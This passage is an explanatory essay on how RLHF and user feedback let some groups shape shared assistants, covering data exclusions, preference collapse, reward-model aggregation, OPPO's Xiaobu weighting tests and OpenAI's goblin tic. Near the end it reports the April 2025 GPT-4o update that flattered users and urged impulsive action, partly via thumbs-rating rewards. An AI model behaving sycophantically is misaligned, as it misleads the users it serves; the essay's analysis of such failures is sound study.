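Light users lose influence as well. Microsoft does not train on the chats of people who use Copilot without signing in, many of whom are probably first-time or occasional users. It also excludes the chats of signed-in users under 18, but King and colleagues found that four of the six developers appeared to include children's chats in training.

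The exclusions by country are the clearest case of unequal influence. Microsoft does not train on user data from Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea or Vietnam. Most people who would write to Copilot in Vietnamese live in Vietnam, so the Vietnamese conversations Microsoft trains on come mainly from emigrants. Microsoft can train on chats from Portugal but not from Brazil, which has far more Portuguese speakers. Microsoft says that more varied conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultures better. By that reasoning, people in the excluded countries give up some quality in return for privacy, although Copilot can still learn their languages from public web text.

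Microsoft cites local privacy law as a reason for introducing training gradually. When it first announced the training, it also excluded the European Economic Area "until further notice", but the EEA is not on the current list of excluded countries. Copilot's personalization is also unavailable in the six countries on that list, so users there can't make up for their lack of influence on the shared model by having Copilot adapt to them.

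Opting out reduces a group's influence just as exclusion does. If 40% of German users and 10% of American users opted out, the average German user would have two thirds of the average American's influence, even if both used the assistant and gave feedback equally often. At both Google and OpenAI, a rating can override an opt-out. When someone who has turned off Keep Activity gives feedback on Gemini, that feedback can include their last 24 hours of chats. People who often rate responses therefore gain influence both through their ratings and through conversations that would otherwise have been excluded.

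### From eligible feedback to training data

Even when a developer has permission to use a message, it may not be useful for training. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) extracted complaints and corrections from a public collection of conversations and used a language model to select those that should apply to everyone who makes the same request. The model selected 47.9% of them. If a user asked for a pasta recipe and then objected that it should be vegan, for example, the model was meant to reject that feedback, because most people who ask for pasta are not vegans. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with 86% of them.

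A filter like this protects other users from one person's tastes, but it is not neutral between groups. It relies on an assumption about what an ordinary user wants, so it will class more feedback as personal when it comes from people who want something else. If a Hindu user objects to beef in a recipe, many households in India would consider the objection a correction of a mistake, while in Texas it would look like a private preference. When the developer pools the feedback that passes the filter, the majority's feedback can still outweigh the minority's.

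Choices made for convenience can also exclude people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only English conversations because they needed to check the labels by hand. That is reasonable for a small research project, but if a developer did the same, none of this feedback would come from conversations in other languages, however many complaints they contained.

Useful corrections may also be lost later, when developers let a model choose the training examples. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model revise faulty replies with and without the user's feedback, then asked a second model to choose the better revision. They looked at cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault. In tests with deliberately planted errors, the second model chose that revision only 55% of the time when a large model had written the revisions. In real conversations the figure was 34%, although it was harder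 there to establish which revision had solved the problem.

### Paid reviewers between the user and the model

Paid reviewers often decide what counts as a good reply to users' requests. At Google, trained reviewers, some from outside companies, read a subset of Gemini chats. They judge whether the replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. OpenAI may send selected parts of users' content to outside companies for labelling, and Microsoft may ask "trained AI experts" to review Copilot conversations.

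If a reviewer at one of these companies received the Nairobi tenant's letter about the leaking roof, the tenant would influence which situation the model learned about, but the reviewer would decide how formal the letter should be. A group can thus supply many of the conversations and still have little influence over the standard the model learns from them.

How much this matters depends on what share of the feedback in the training data comes from paid raters. Suppose users supply a tenth of the feedback, paid raters supply the rest, and every judgment counts equally. If programmers give 64% of the users' feedback, they account for 6.4% of the total and other users for 3.6%. The programmers' lead shrinks from about 28 percentage points to less than three, and the country where a vendor recruits its raters could easily matter more.

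The companies' privacy terms leave open Lambert's question of who these raters are. They mention training and confidentiality, which protect the user, but a rater's country, first language and age matter more for who influences the model. One advantage of paid raters over volunteers is that a developer can choose them, so it could hire speakers of many languages in planned proportions.

Privacy rules make it harder to check afterwards whether feedback is balanced across users. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it and does not combine it with the user's other conversations. This protects people who rate a sensitive chat, but makes it difficult to limit how much one person contributes or to give more weight to people who seldom rate. Google also disconnects chats from the account before outside reviewers see them, but it may keep related data such as language and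 location with the reviewed chats for up to three years. It could use those records to compare each language's share of reviewed chats with its share of Gemini users.

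## What happens to smaller groups when preferences are pooled?

Even if every user gives the same amount of feedback and all of it reaches the reward model, smaller groups can still lose out, because training can make the assistant almost always reply the way a modest majority of users prefers. This can happen in a single round of training, even if no users leave and no early lead compounds.

### How 60% becomes 98%

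Suppose 60% of users prefer a formal letter to their landlord and 40% prefer a friendly one. These users compare the two many times, and the developer fits one reward model to all the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 60% win rate means the formal letter scores ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 higher than the friendly one.

The developer then trains the assistant to write letters that score highly, minus a penalty that grows as the assistant moves away from the starting model. If r is a reply's score and b is the strength of the penalty, training that runs to completion gives each reply a probability proportional to:

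(probability in the starting model) × exp(r / b)

Assume a neutral starting model, which writes each letter half the time. The trained assistant then writes the formal letter this often:

| Users who prefer the formal letter | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 100% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | 100% |

When the penalty b is 1, the assistant reproduces the 60/40 split among its users. When b is 0.1, the 60% nearly always get the letter they prefer, and the other 40% get theirs about once in sixty requests. The difference between the two groups' chances grows from 20 percentage points to 97. The urn model gives the same result if 1/b replaces the exponent g, so a penalty of 0.1 has the effect of g = 10 in a single step.

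A weak penalty also makes the assistant very sensitive to each group's share of the feedback when two groups are close in size. At b = 0.1, it writes the formal letter 88% of the time if people who like formality supply 55% of the feedback, and 12% of the time if they supply 45%. A small difference in how often the two groups rate replies could therefore reverse the assistant's usual style.

The average user gains from the weaker penalty, so a developer who tracked only average satisfaction would see an improvement. At b = 1, a user picked at random gets their preferred letter 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), compared with almost 60% at b = 0.1.

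### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) coined the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a model virtually disregards what the minority prefers. They point out that, without any penalty, a 51/49 split among raters is enough to make the model give only the majority's reply.

When there is a penalty, they blame the starting model rather than a small b. If the starting model writes the formal letter nine times in ten, training on the 60/40 split raises that to 93%, even at b = 1. If it instead writes the friendly letter nine times in ten, the trained assistant writes the formal one only 14% of the time, although most users prefer it. The starting model can thus override the preferences of a majority as well as a minority. If it never produces a particular reply, the trained assistant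 won't either, whatever users think of that reply.

Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided starting models are by generating pairs of replies from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In most pairs, the starting model gave one reply nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect that length is partly responsible, since a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks with each added token. The measurement probably overstates the harm to minorities, because a model could write friendly letters often, each worded differently, even if any one long friendly letter may be very improbable as an exact sequence of words.

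The proposed remedy changes the penalty to reward variety, so that the ideal output matches the reward model's split. On Llama-2-7B, with b set to 1, the mismatch between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on the paper's scale. The text became somewhat less fluent, as measured by perplexity, which rose from 4.82 to 5.64 (lower is better). Matching the split also has a drawback for users, since someone who wants a formal letter would get a friendly one 40% of the time.

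### What a comparison leaves out

A comparison records which reply someone preferred, but not who they were or how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, which is slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the grant.

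Suppose 80% of the students are high-income, and the information annoys each of them by 1 point but benefits each low-income student by 10 points. Including it helps by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, yet it loses 80% of comparisons. If it benefited each low-income student by only 1 point, including it would do harm on average (−0.6 points), but the comparisons would come out the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that when there is hidden context, no method that uses only comparisons, however many, can always rank options correctly by average benefit.

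They also worked out what the reward model learns instead. If raters see every pair of replies equally often, its scores rank the replies by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by how often each beats the others on average. This is not the same as majority rule. Suppose a blunt letter joins the other two, and users rank the three like this:

- 60% put formal first, friendly second and blunt last.
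- 40% put friendly first, blunt second and formal last.

The formal letter beats each of the others 60% of the time, for an average of 60%. The friendly letter beats the formal one 40% of the time and the blunt one 100% of the time, for an average of 70%. The friendly letter therefore gets the highest score, even though 60% of users prefer the formal one. If the blunt letter is removed, the formal one scores highest. The developer's choice of which replies to compare can thus determine which group's preference prevails.

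Borda count also rewards people who misstate their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer the blunt letter to the friendly one, the friendly letter's average would drop to 40%, and the formal letter would win with 60%. An organised group of users could do this.

Pooling ranks replies by average benefit under some conditions, such as when people's opinions are spread around the average in the same way for every reply. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because opinions about the grant vary far more than opinions about something like an essay deadline.

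A developer can at least detect such disagreement without knowing who the raters are. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single number. They used an Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained on each set separately, differences between the replies accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in scores. When they trained on the mixed data, the share fell to 53%, a sign that people were judging by different standards. The method flags the replies people disagree about, but the developer still has to decide whose view should prevail.

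### How far the average can fall

Pooled training can serve even the average user poorly. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study how poorly by measuring a method's distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best average benefit any assistant could achieve to the average benefit the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means that users may get, on average, only half the benefit that was possible.

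Their model gives each person a value between 0 and 1 for every reply, and a number c (they write β) for how reliably people choose the reply they value more. At c = 4, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 98% of the time. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c / 2) × (1 + e^−c) / (1 − e^−c)

when there are many possible replies. This comes to 1.08 at c = 1, 2.07 at c = 4 and 5.0 at c = 10. Oddly, more reliable choices make things worse. A person who always picks the preferred reply gives the same answer whether the preference is mild or desperate, while a hesitant person's occasional slips reveal that the two replies were close.

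The proof uses a small group with a lot at stake. For example, at c = 4, suppose 17% of users value one special reply at 1 and all the others at 0, while the remaining 83% value the special reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. The minority nearly always votes for the special reply, and the majority votes against it only a little more than half the time, so the special reply wins almost exactly half its comparisons. Every other reply does too, so the votes don't distinguish the special reply from the rest, even though it is worth 0.17 on average and the others 0.083.

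If each user makes several comparisons, a method that links each person's answers might identify the special reply, though the standard methods do not. The developer would also have to track who gave which answer, which is harder at Anthropic because it separates feedback from user IDs.

Among existing methods, Gölz and colleagues found that Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It uses head-to-head votes instead of scores, and looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat. The standard method, which uses a reward model, has a worse guarantee, and its distortion can grow exponentially with c when training has to stay close to a starting model. The reward model best fits the replies that raters compared most often. If the starting model almost never produces those, the assistant has to choose among replies whose scores are unreliable.

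However, Nash learning does not protect minorities. If the formal and friendly letters were the only options and there were no penalty, a model trained this way would write the formal one every time, because 60% of users prefer it.

These are worst cases. To measure the effect on real tastes, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They turned each person's ratings into one simulated comparison, trained on most people's comparisons, and used the remaining people's ratings to test how well the result served them. They looked at six overlapping groups: everyone, and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home.

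Pooled training raised average satisfaction compared with serving all four coffees equally often, but lowered it for several groups. The worst-served group had a distortion of 1.28 under pooled Nash learning, meaning that the best single mix for that group would have satisfied it about 28% more. Serving the coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups after looking at a tenth of the data, partly because their tastes were unusual, so the typical group probably loses less.

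### When pooling does no harm

Groups do not conflict when they want the same thing, such as the right month in a letter. Brodkey and colleagues illustrated this in a second experiment, in which a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, simulated sixteen kinds of reader and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. Few of the simulated readers liked either of the two factually wrong answers best. Pooled training also helped the worst-served group here, reducing its distortion from 1.74 to 1.36. The remaining loss came from readers wanting different things from a correct answer.

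Groups also do not conflict when the request reveals what each person wants. If users who like friendly letters ask for "a friendly letter", the reward model can learn to score friendliness highly for that request. In the simplest case, given by Brodkey and colleagues, two equally large groups each value a different reply at 1 and the other at 0. Any assistant that treats everyone alike delivers an average value of 0.5, compared with 1 for an assistant that can tell the groups apart.

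The language of a request can also hint at which group the user belongs to. A reward model with enough Swahili comparisons can learn a separate tone for requests in Swahili. But it cannot distinguish a tenant in Nairobi from a tenant in London when both type the same English sentence and expect different letters. Conflict should therefore be most common between groups that phrase their requests alike.

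### Training for the worst-off group

One proposed fix keeps a single assistant for everyone but changes its training objective. MaxMin-RLHF (2024) fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons, then trains the assistant to raise the average score of whichever group scores lowest, minus the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. Distributionally robust training similarly focuses on the worst-off group, which it defines as the one with the highest prediction error.

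In the letter example, suppose each user values their preferred letter at 1 and the other at 0. The lower of the two groups' scores is then highest when the assistant writes each letter half the time. Compared with pooled training at b = 0.1, this raises the minority's chance of getting its letter from 2% to 50% and lowers the majority's from 98% to 50%.

A small group supplies few comparisons, so its own reward model may be poor. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, found that MaxMin-RLHF served a minority badly when the minority supplied little of the data, and came near parity only when the minority's share reached about 20%. Their alternative learns a common set of traits, such as whether an answer is correct or brief, from everyone's comparisons. For each group, it then learns only how much weight the group gives each trait. The error in a group's scores therefore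 shrinks as the whole dataset grows, not just that group's part of it.

They tested both methods on three tasks with simulated groups:

- In continuing film reviews, the majority wanted brevity, while the minority cared mostly about a positive tone.
- In school mathematics, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority detailed ones.
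- In dialogue, the majority wanted replies to be harmless as well as helpful, and the minority cared only about helpfulness.

The table gives each group's average score, where higher is better. Scores are not comparable between tasks.

| Task and minority's share of the data | Minority, MaxMin | Minority, SharedRep | Majority, MaxMin | Majority, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.445 | 0.693 |
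| Film reviews, 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics, 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 0.405 | 0.598 |
| Mathematics, 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 0.574 | 0.587 |
| Mathematics, 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 0.522 | 0.599 |
| Dialogue, 1% | −0.038 | 0.017 | −0.119 | −0.329 |

Mukherjee and colleagues compared SharedRep-RLHF with MaxMin-RLHF and with a version given the groups' true preferences. SharedRep-RLHF did better than MaxMin-RLHF for the smallest minorities, and on film reviews it did better for the majority too. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better for the minority when that group made up 15% or 20% of the data. In the dialogue task with a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF helped the minority slightly but made results considerably worse for the majority, which was already the worse-off group. Because the comparison did not include ordinary pooled training, these scores do not show how much either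 method improves on it.

Brodkey and colleagues instead let the replies depend on which groups a user belongs to, without building a separate model for each user. Their method reduced the worst group's distortion in the coffee data from 1.28 to 1.08. But for the same guarantee, a group that makes up 1% of users still requires twenty times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 20%.

All three methods depend on knowing or guessing which group each user belongs to. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, object that in real use nobody has labelled users as majority or minority. They train two models, assign each user to the one that better predicts that user's conversations, retrain each model on its assigned users, and repeat. The resulting groups need not match any that people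 would recognise. In their data, from emotional-support chats, the "minority" was people who gave high ratings no more than 60% of the time, so a developer could protect that group and still neglect one defined by language, such as Swahili speakers.

### One person, one vote

Another repair is to reweight the comparisons instead of changing the goal. The developer could divide each comparison's weight by the total number of comparisons the same person has made, so that everyone who gives feedback counts equally.

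In *Equality of Voice* (2018), Chakraborty, Patro and colleagues proposed this principle for lists such as Twitter's trending topics. In their data on about 15 million American users, only 0.052% on average took part in choosing the trending topics at any one time, and only 35% of them "voted" just once. Most trends had the support of less than 0.001% of users, or about 150 people. Chakraborty and colleagues used recommendation software to predict how silent users would have ranked the topics, and counted those predictions as votes.

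Giving each person one vote can change which group's preference an assistant follows without helping the group that loses. Suppose the programmers who made up 40% of users but supplied 67% of the feedback like terse replies, while everyone else likes explanations. With ordinary pooling at b = 0.1, the assistant is terse 99.9% of the time. With one vote per person, it gives explanations 98% of the time and neglects the programmers instead.

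*Equality of Voice* uses the single transferable vote to represent smaller groups. Each person ranks the options, and if their top choice is eliminated, their vote passes to their next choice. A group with a third of the votes can secure a few places on a list of ten. On the Twitter data, the topics chosen by this rule had less demographic bias than Twitter's own selection. An assistant usually gives one reply, so there are no places to divide among groups unless it offers several drafts and lets the user choose.

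Software that predicts votes has the least data on the people who have used the service least, so its predictions for them are likely to resemble the tastes of more active users. Counting silent users equally could then give extra weight to the active users they are assumed to resemble.

### The average or the worst-off?

MaxMin-RLHF is designed to ignore group size. If 99% of users wanted formal letters and 1% wanted friendly ones, it would still write each half the time, so only 50% of requests would produce the preferred letter, down from 99% if every letter were formal. Anyone who could get a few users recognised as a group would gain outsized influence. Defenders can reply that a group's size is a poor measure of what its members have at stake, as the Pell Grant example suggests, but that argument is much weaker for the tone of a letter than it is for financial aid.

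Noise makes the problem worse because the assistant trains on whichever group appears worst off, and a group with few comparisons can look worst off by chance. SharedRep-RLHF reduces this risk by using data from other groups and allowing for uncertainty in its scores. It still has to identify the right group, which requires steeply more data as groups become more alike. In the more favourable of two cases that Mukherjee and colleagues analyse, halving the difference between the worst-off group and the next one multiplies the number of comparisons needed by sixteen.

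Comparisons alone also cannot show that one group is worse off than another, because they determine only the differences between scores within each group. Brodkey and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring each group against the best that a single mix of replies could do for that group, but they still have to assume that everyone's values lie on the same scale from 0 to 1.

Averaging is defensible, and Gölz and colleagues call high average benefit a "minimal requirement" for an assistant that serves people with different preferences. An average that counts how strongly people feel can also protect a minority. In the Pell Grant example, it favours including the information because the low-income students gain so much. Those students lose out because pooled comparisons fail to measure that average. On giving intense preferences more weight, Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that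 catering to the most extreme ones "could be quite dangerous".

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, rejects averaging preferences because the result fits a hypothetical user who may not exist. A person may be in the minority on formality, length and directness, and then the assistant is wrong for them on all three. A simple calculation gives this some support. If each of the three preferences splits 60/40 independently and the assistant always follows the majority, only 22% of users get all three of their preferences, and 6% get none. The average user still gets 1.8 of the three, compared with 1.5 from an assistant that picks each style at random. An assistant can therefore do better on average while suiting few people completely, and a developer who reports only the average will not find out whom it suits least.

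## Has feedback from one group changed a deployed assistant for others?

The calculations about letters and coffees start from measured or assumed tastes. The developer of a live product doesn't know users' tastes and usually changes several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether one group's feedback has altered what everyone else gets. The cleanest test would be to train two versions of an assistant on the same kind of feedback, give one group's feedback less weight in one version, and assign users to the versions at random. The Chinese phone maker OPPO has done something close to this with Xiaobu, its phone assistant, which has over 150 million monthly users.

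### Giving active users less weight

When someone opens the assistant Xiaobu, it suggests up to three requests to tap, such as a question about tomorrow's weather. *InitGen* (Shi, Chen et al., 2026) describes the small language model that writes these suggestions. The model receives the user's past clicks, city and a short description of their interests, and writes five candidates. Other software then filters and ranks them and decides which to show.

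The model learns from implicit feedback. A set of five suggestions counts as good if the user taps at least one of those displayed, and as bad if the user taps none. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) then trains the model to make sets like the good ones more likely and sets like the bad ones less likely. Unlike the reward models described earlier, KTO does not need two replies to the same request.

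Active users dominate these logs because they see more suggestions and also tap a larger fraction of them. Balancing the training data probably adds to their influence. Taps are rare, and the model produced garbled text when it trained on the natural mixture, so the team kept every set of suggestions that received a tap and discarded enough of the others that half of the training examples contain one. The examples with taps come disproportionately from people who tap a lot.

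Shi and colleagues do not report what share of the training data came from active users, but their click counts allow a rough estimate. In one of their tests, people with above-average past click rates saw 23% of the suggestions and made 43% of the clicks. If the training data resembled that traffic, these people supplied about a third of it.

To reduce the imbalance, the team sorted users into groups by how often they had used the assistant, and multiplied each training example by a weight:

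weight = 0.5 + 1 / (1 + exp(−(average click rate − group's click rate)))

The click rates are in percent. A group that clicks at the average rate gets a weight of 1. If the average is 1.06%, a group with a click rate of 2.01% gets a weight of 0.78, and a group with a click rate of 0.78% gets a weight of 1.07. In the rough estimate above, these weights would lower the high-click users' share of the training data from about 33% to 26%. That is a mild correction compared with giving each person equal total weight. The formula doesn't account for how many examples a person supplies, so someone who opens Xiaobu fifty times a day still has far more influence than someone who opens it once.

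OPPO then randomly assigned users to a version trained with these weights or to an otherwise identical version without them, and ran the test for at least a week.

| Users' past click rate | Clicks without weights | Clicks with weights | Click rate without weights | Click rate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below average | 12,876 | 13,906 | 0.78% | 0.85% |
| Above average | 9,692 | 9,830 | 2.01% | 2.03% |
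| All users | 22,568 | 23,736 | 1.06% | 1.12% |

Users with low past click rates clicked about 8% more often with the weights, and the rest about 1% more often. (The paper gives 9% for the first group because it calculates the change from rounded rates.)

Shi and colleagues give no margin of error for these figures. If each displayed suggestion were independent, the low-click users' gain would be about six times a typical chance fluctuation, and the high-click users' gain would be smaller than one. The real margins are wider, because one person may see many suggestions and respond to them all in the same way. If we still assume independence, the ratio between the two groups' click rates fell from 2.58 to 2.41, which is more than chance would easily explain. The absolute gap shrank only from 1.23 to 1.19 percentage points, which could well be chance.

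The test is still the best evidence that the second link, from influence to service, holds in a real product. When OPPO changed how much some people's behaviour counted in training, other people responded differently to the result.

The reason is less clear. If the two groups had wanted different suggestions, the high-click users should have received worse ones when their weight fell, and there is no sign that they did. Perhaps taps from people who tap almost anything reveal little about which suggestions are good, so giving those taps less weight improved the data for everybody. Or perhaps the model can use an active user's long click history to tailor suggestions whatever the shared parameters favour, while a person with few past clicks depends on the defaults. If the first explanation is right, active users had been adding noise to the training data, which is a different problem from imposing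 their tastes on others.

Clicks are also a poor measure of welfare, because tapping takes no effort and people do it out of curiosity or by accident. The two cohorts are defined by how much users click, not by social group. A retired teacher who talks to Xiaobu all day but ignores its suggestions would be a low-click user, so the result does not show a gain for novices, older people or speakers of a particular language.

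The test also covered only one stage of development. OPPO's final system retrains daily on a moving window of recent data, much like the urn in which each round replaces the old shares. Daily retraining raised the overall click rate by a further 20%, but Shi and colleagues do not break this gain down by cohort.

### When training on clicks served some users worse

An overlapping team worked on a different part of Xiaobu, the follow-up requests it suggests after answering a question. *ToolRec* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who has dropped a phone in water. Along with written advice, the assistant offers "Help me clean the speaker", which starts the phone's own tool for ejecting water.

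For one week in April 2026, the team sent 5% of Xiaobu's traffic to each of several versions of the assistant. One was not trained on clicks, another had ordinary KTO training, which treats everyone's clicks and non-clicks alike, and a third, ToolRec, used adjusted weights.

| Version | Click rate, high-click users | Click rate, low-click users |
|---|---|---|
| No training on clicks | 0.8330 | 0.0939 |
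| Ordinary KTO | 0.8417 | 0.0904 |
| ToolRec | 0.8358 | 0.0945 |

Ordinary training raised the click rate of people who already clicked a lot by 1.0% and lowered that of people who seldom clicked by 3.7%, which widened the gap between them. The overall click rate rose from 0.3095 to 0.3167, so the training looks successful if only the total is measured. The shift is much smaller than the preference collapse that theory allows, but it is in the same direction and occurred in a product with real users.

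Luo and colleagues again give no margins of error, and their test is weaker than the first one because it only compares training on clicks with no such training, without varying how much the high-click users count. Low-click users may have lost out because other people's clicks outweighed theirs, or because the training wrongly treated a lack of clicks as dislike.

Luo and colleagues suspect the second. When a very inactive user ignores a suggestion, they argue, the usual reason is that the person didn't feel like interacting, whatever the quality of the suggestion. But if someone who usually taps ignores one, it was probably a bad suggestion. They therefore weight clicks and non-clicks in opposite directions:

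weight of a click = 1 − 0.25 × tanh(d)

weight of a non-click = 1 + 0.25 × tanh(d)

d is the user's click rate minus 0.07, divided by a measure of how much click rates vary between users. The function tanh always gives a value between −1 and 1, so the weights stay between 0.75 and 1.25. The threshold of 0.07 is the upper quartile of click rates, so only the quarter of users who click most count as active.

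The two systems agree about clicks and disagree about silence:

| Feedback | Weight in InitGen | Activity weight in ToolRec |
|---|---|---|
| Active user clicks | lower | lower |
| Active user doesn't click | lower | higher |
| Inactive user clicks | higher | higher |
| Inactive user doesn't click | higher | lower |

The disagreement matters because almost all the feedback from people who seldom click consists of non-clicks. InitGen's formula increases these people's total influence on the model, while ToolRec's reduces it and relies on their few clicks. If Luo and colleagues are right about non-clicks, discounting them removes noise. But some people don't click because the suggestions don't suit them, and ToolRec discounts that evidence of a poor fit.

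In the complete ToolRec system, a second weight favours suggestions that launch one of 708 phone functions. The system uses the larger of the two weights for a click and the smaller for a non-click. The second weight is never below 1 for a click or above 1 for a non-click, so if OPPO runs the published formulas, the activity weight makes no difference for active users. It can only raise the weight of inactive users' clicks and lower that of their non-clicks. An active user's non-click still counts for more than an inactive user's, but only because the system lowers the weight of the inactive user's non-click.

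ToolRec brought the low-click users back to 0.0945, slightly above their level without training on clicks. Luo and colleagues credit the activity weight, which is plausible, but the complete system also includes the preference for phone functions. When they tested the activity weight alone, the overall click rate rose from 0.3051 to 0.3090, but they did not split that result by user type.

Their data also give a reason to distrust clicks as a measure of good service. A language model judged whether suggestions fitted the conversation, using a sample of 1,000 from each version. It accepted 97.1% from the version without click training, 95.6% from ordinary KTO and 95.7% from ToolRec. Differences this large are close to the limit of what chance could produce in samples of this size, but they suggest that people may have clicked more on slightly less relevant suggestions.

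Both experiments concern the suggestions around a conversation. OPPO did not test whether the weights changed the answers Xiaobu gives, which matter more to most users.

### A habit that spread from one personality

A style can also spread from a few users' settings to the replies everyone else gets, without any user voting for it. In late 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to count its verbal tics. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that after the launch of the model GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often and "gremlin" 52% more often, mostly in metaphors. Both became more frequent still with GPT-5.4, a few months later.

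Much of the increase came from a single setting. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions of goblins were therefore about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

OpenAI then compared replies to the same training tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, a reward it had designed to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the replies with goblins or gremlins. The people who chose Nerdy had asked for a playful assistant, but the higher scores for creature words did not come from their votes. OpenAI wrote the personality's instructions and designed the reward, and it had not intended the reward to favour those words.

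OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins became more common in training with those instructions, they also became more common without the instructions, by nearly the same proportion. This is probably because all the personalities run on the same model, so training for one style can change the others.

The tic also spread from one model to the next. Developers often train a model on replies that earlier versions wrote, and OpenAI found many examples containing goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. A tic that a reward has made common can therefore become more common in the next model, without further feedback from users. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and the creatures became rarer in GPT-5.4's replies. But GPT-5.5, which never offered Nerdy, mentioned them more often than GPT-5.4 had, because its training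 had begun before OpenAI found the cause.

The company removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. It also added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, where employees had noticed GPT-5.5 mentioning goblins often, to suppress these mentions.

The evidence for this account is fairly strong, although it comes from OpenAI's own investigation and the company words its conclusion cautiously. OpenAI could see directly which responses the reward scored higher, and it tracked the habit during training both with and without the Nerdy instructions. The evidence shows that a style rewarded in a small share of conversations can spread to the rest, which is one way a shared model could shift towards one group. But it does not establish that feedback from Nerdy users had that effect.

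The word "goblin" was also unusually easy to catch, because it was strange enough for people to notice and a company can search for a word. If a developer rewarded short, blunt replies in a mode that mostly programmers use, and this made letters to landlords a little blunter, the developer would have no single word to search for. The tenant in Nairobi would have no way of knowing that the tone came from a setting for programmers.

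### What thumbs ratings did to GPT-4o

User ratings contributed to a notorious change in ChatGPT's behaviour. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the model sycophantic. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including the reward based on thumbs ratings and better use of memory and of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies.

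Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested that they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had tested it for sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should, and that night it changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. A developer that watches its model can stop an unwelcome change within days, at least when the change is this obvious and affects this many people. A slow drift that bothered only a small group might not prompt the same response, particularly if the company judges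 its trials by average ratings.

The rollback does not show which change caused the problem, since OpenAI withdrew them all together. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. It also acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit all 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

Outsiders disagreed about how much to infer. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who understood this to be the first time the company had added a reward based on thumbs ratings. Lowe considered any use of such ratings risky. OpenAI's first statement seems to conflict with his understanding that this was the first time, because it describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of how the company teaches its models. Mowshowitz regards the ratings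 as a known cause of sycophancy and criticises OpenAI for not promising to stop training on them. John Pressman, also quoted there, objects that the company published too little for outsiders to know what had gone wrong.

OpenAI gives no breakdown of the ratings by country, age, language or amount of use, so it is unclear whether one group changed the assistant for everyone. That would clearly be the case if the ratings came mostly from a small minority who liked flattery more than others do. But most people may like being agreed with, at least at the moment they give a rating, in which case a representative sample of users would have pushed the model the same way.

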